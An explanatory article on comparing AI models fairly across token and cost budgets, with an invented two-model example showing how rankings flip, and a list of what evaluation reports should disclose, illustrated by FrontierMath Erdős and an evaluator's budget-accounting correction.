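An evaluator can test models at several token limits, rather than just one, and plot score against limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) did this in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, using four models, three reasoning tests and seven limits between 64 and 4,096 tokens. The ranking of the models changed with the limit on all three tests. Between 3% and 19% of questions also had lower accuracy at some larger limit, even after the researchers allowed for answers that the limit had cut off. One score at a large limit therefore doesn't show how a model does at a smaller one.

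### Two invented models

Suppose model A scores 50% at 1,000 tokens per task and gains 6 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, while model B scores 35% at 1,000 tokens and gains 15 points per tenfold increase. A's tokens cost $1 per million and B's cost $10. These numbers are invented.

| Tokens per task | A's score | A's cost | B's score | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | $0.001 | 35% | $0.01 |
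| 10,000 | 56% | $0.01 | 50% | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | 62% | $0.10 | 65% | $1 |
| 1,000,000 | 68% | $1 | 80% | $10 |

The curves cross at about 46,000 tokens, where both models score 60%. If the pattern continues, they cross later when plotted against money, at about $2.15 per task, because B's tokens cost ten times as much. Each rule for a fair comparison uses a different part of these curves.

| Rule | Result | Question it answers |
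|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, with room for 1,000 tokens | A leads, 50% to 35% | Which model does better with this prompt as it stands? |
| Equal tokens, 100,000 each | B leads, 65% to 62% | Which model makes better use of 100,000 tokens? |
| Equal cost, $1 each | A leads, 68% to 65% | Which model is the better purchase at $1 per task? |
| Best-known method for each, up to a million tokens | B leads, 80% to 68% | Which model has shown the higher ability within that limit? |
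| Whole curve | A leads at small budgets, B at large ones | Which model is better at a given budget? |

All five results are correct, and a developer could truthfully advertise either model as the winner. The whole curve gives the most information but takes the most testing to produce, and it applies only to the prompt and harness the evaluator used.

Suppose someone finds a better prompt for A that adds 10 points at every budget, without adding tokens or information about the tasks. This reveals latent capability. A's whole curve moves up, and the crossing moves from 46,000 tokens to about 600,000. Giving A ten times as many tokens with the old prompt moves it along its old curve, for a gain of 6 points from added computation. You can't tell these two kinds of gain apart from a single pair of before-and-after scores, or from a compute-equivalent gain.

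### What a report should disclose

A reader comparing an old model on an old prompt with a new model on a new prompt needs at least one more run, in which only the model or only the method changes, to tell which caused the difference. That run can use the old model with the new prompt or the new model with the old one. Having both runs is better, because a method can help one model far more than another, as the 32 chains did on MMLU.

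Sometimes the developer has withdrawn the old model, so nobody can test it again. A later evaluator can then still run the new model with the old method, but only if the original report describes that method fully. It should include:

- the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the date of the test
- the full prompt, including any solved examples, and the rule for sampling
- the harness and tools, including what the software keeps, summarises or deletes between turns
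- the limits on tokens, attempts, time and money, the amounts each model actually used, the prices, and how many runs stopped at a limit
- the way the evaluator chose the final answer, and any feedback the model received before giving it
- how many prompts and setups the evaluator tried for each model, and whether they chose the best one on the test questions themselves
- the result of every attempt on every problem, including failures
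- any human help during the attempts, and any solutions that the model could have seen in training

Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that public announcements of AI solutions to mathematical problems often leave out the failed attempts, the cost and the extent of human guidance. These omissions, they say, make it impossible to calculate a success rate or compare models.

Clear labels showing how each score was obtained help readers who see only the scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes results by harness and connects a model's scores at different levels of reasoning. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the test's 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. It separates official runs from Epoch's other attempts and from solutions found elsewhere, because only official runs count towards a model's score. Published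 solutions can enter later models' training data, but Epoch can exclude the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

Detailed records also let evaluators correct their own mistakes. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the harness charged it at Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated each cost from the token counts and removed a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, over the $300 budget, which reduced Astra's score from three problems to two. They couldn't correct for the effect on Astra's pacing, since its budget display showed about $140 left when it had spent $300.
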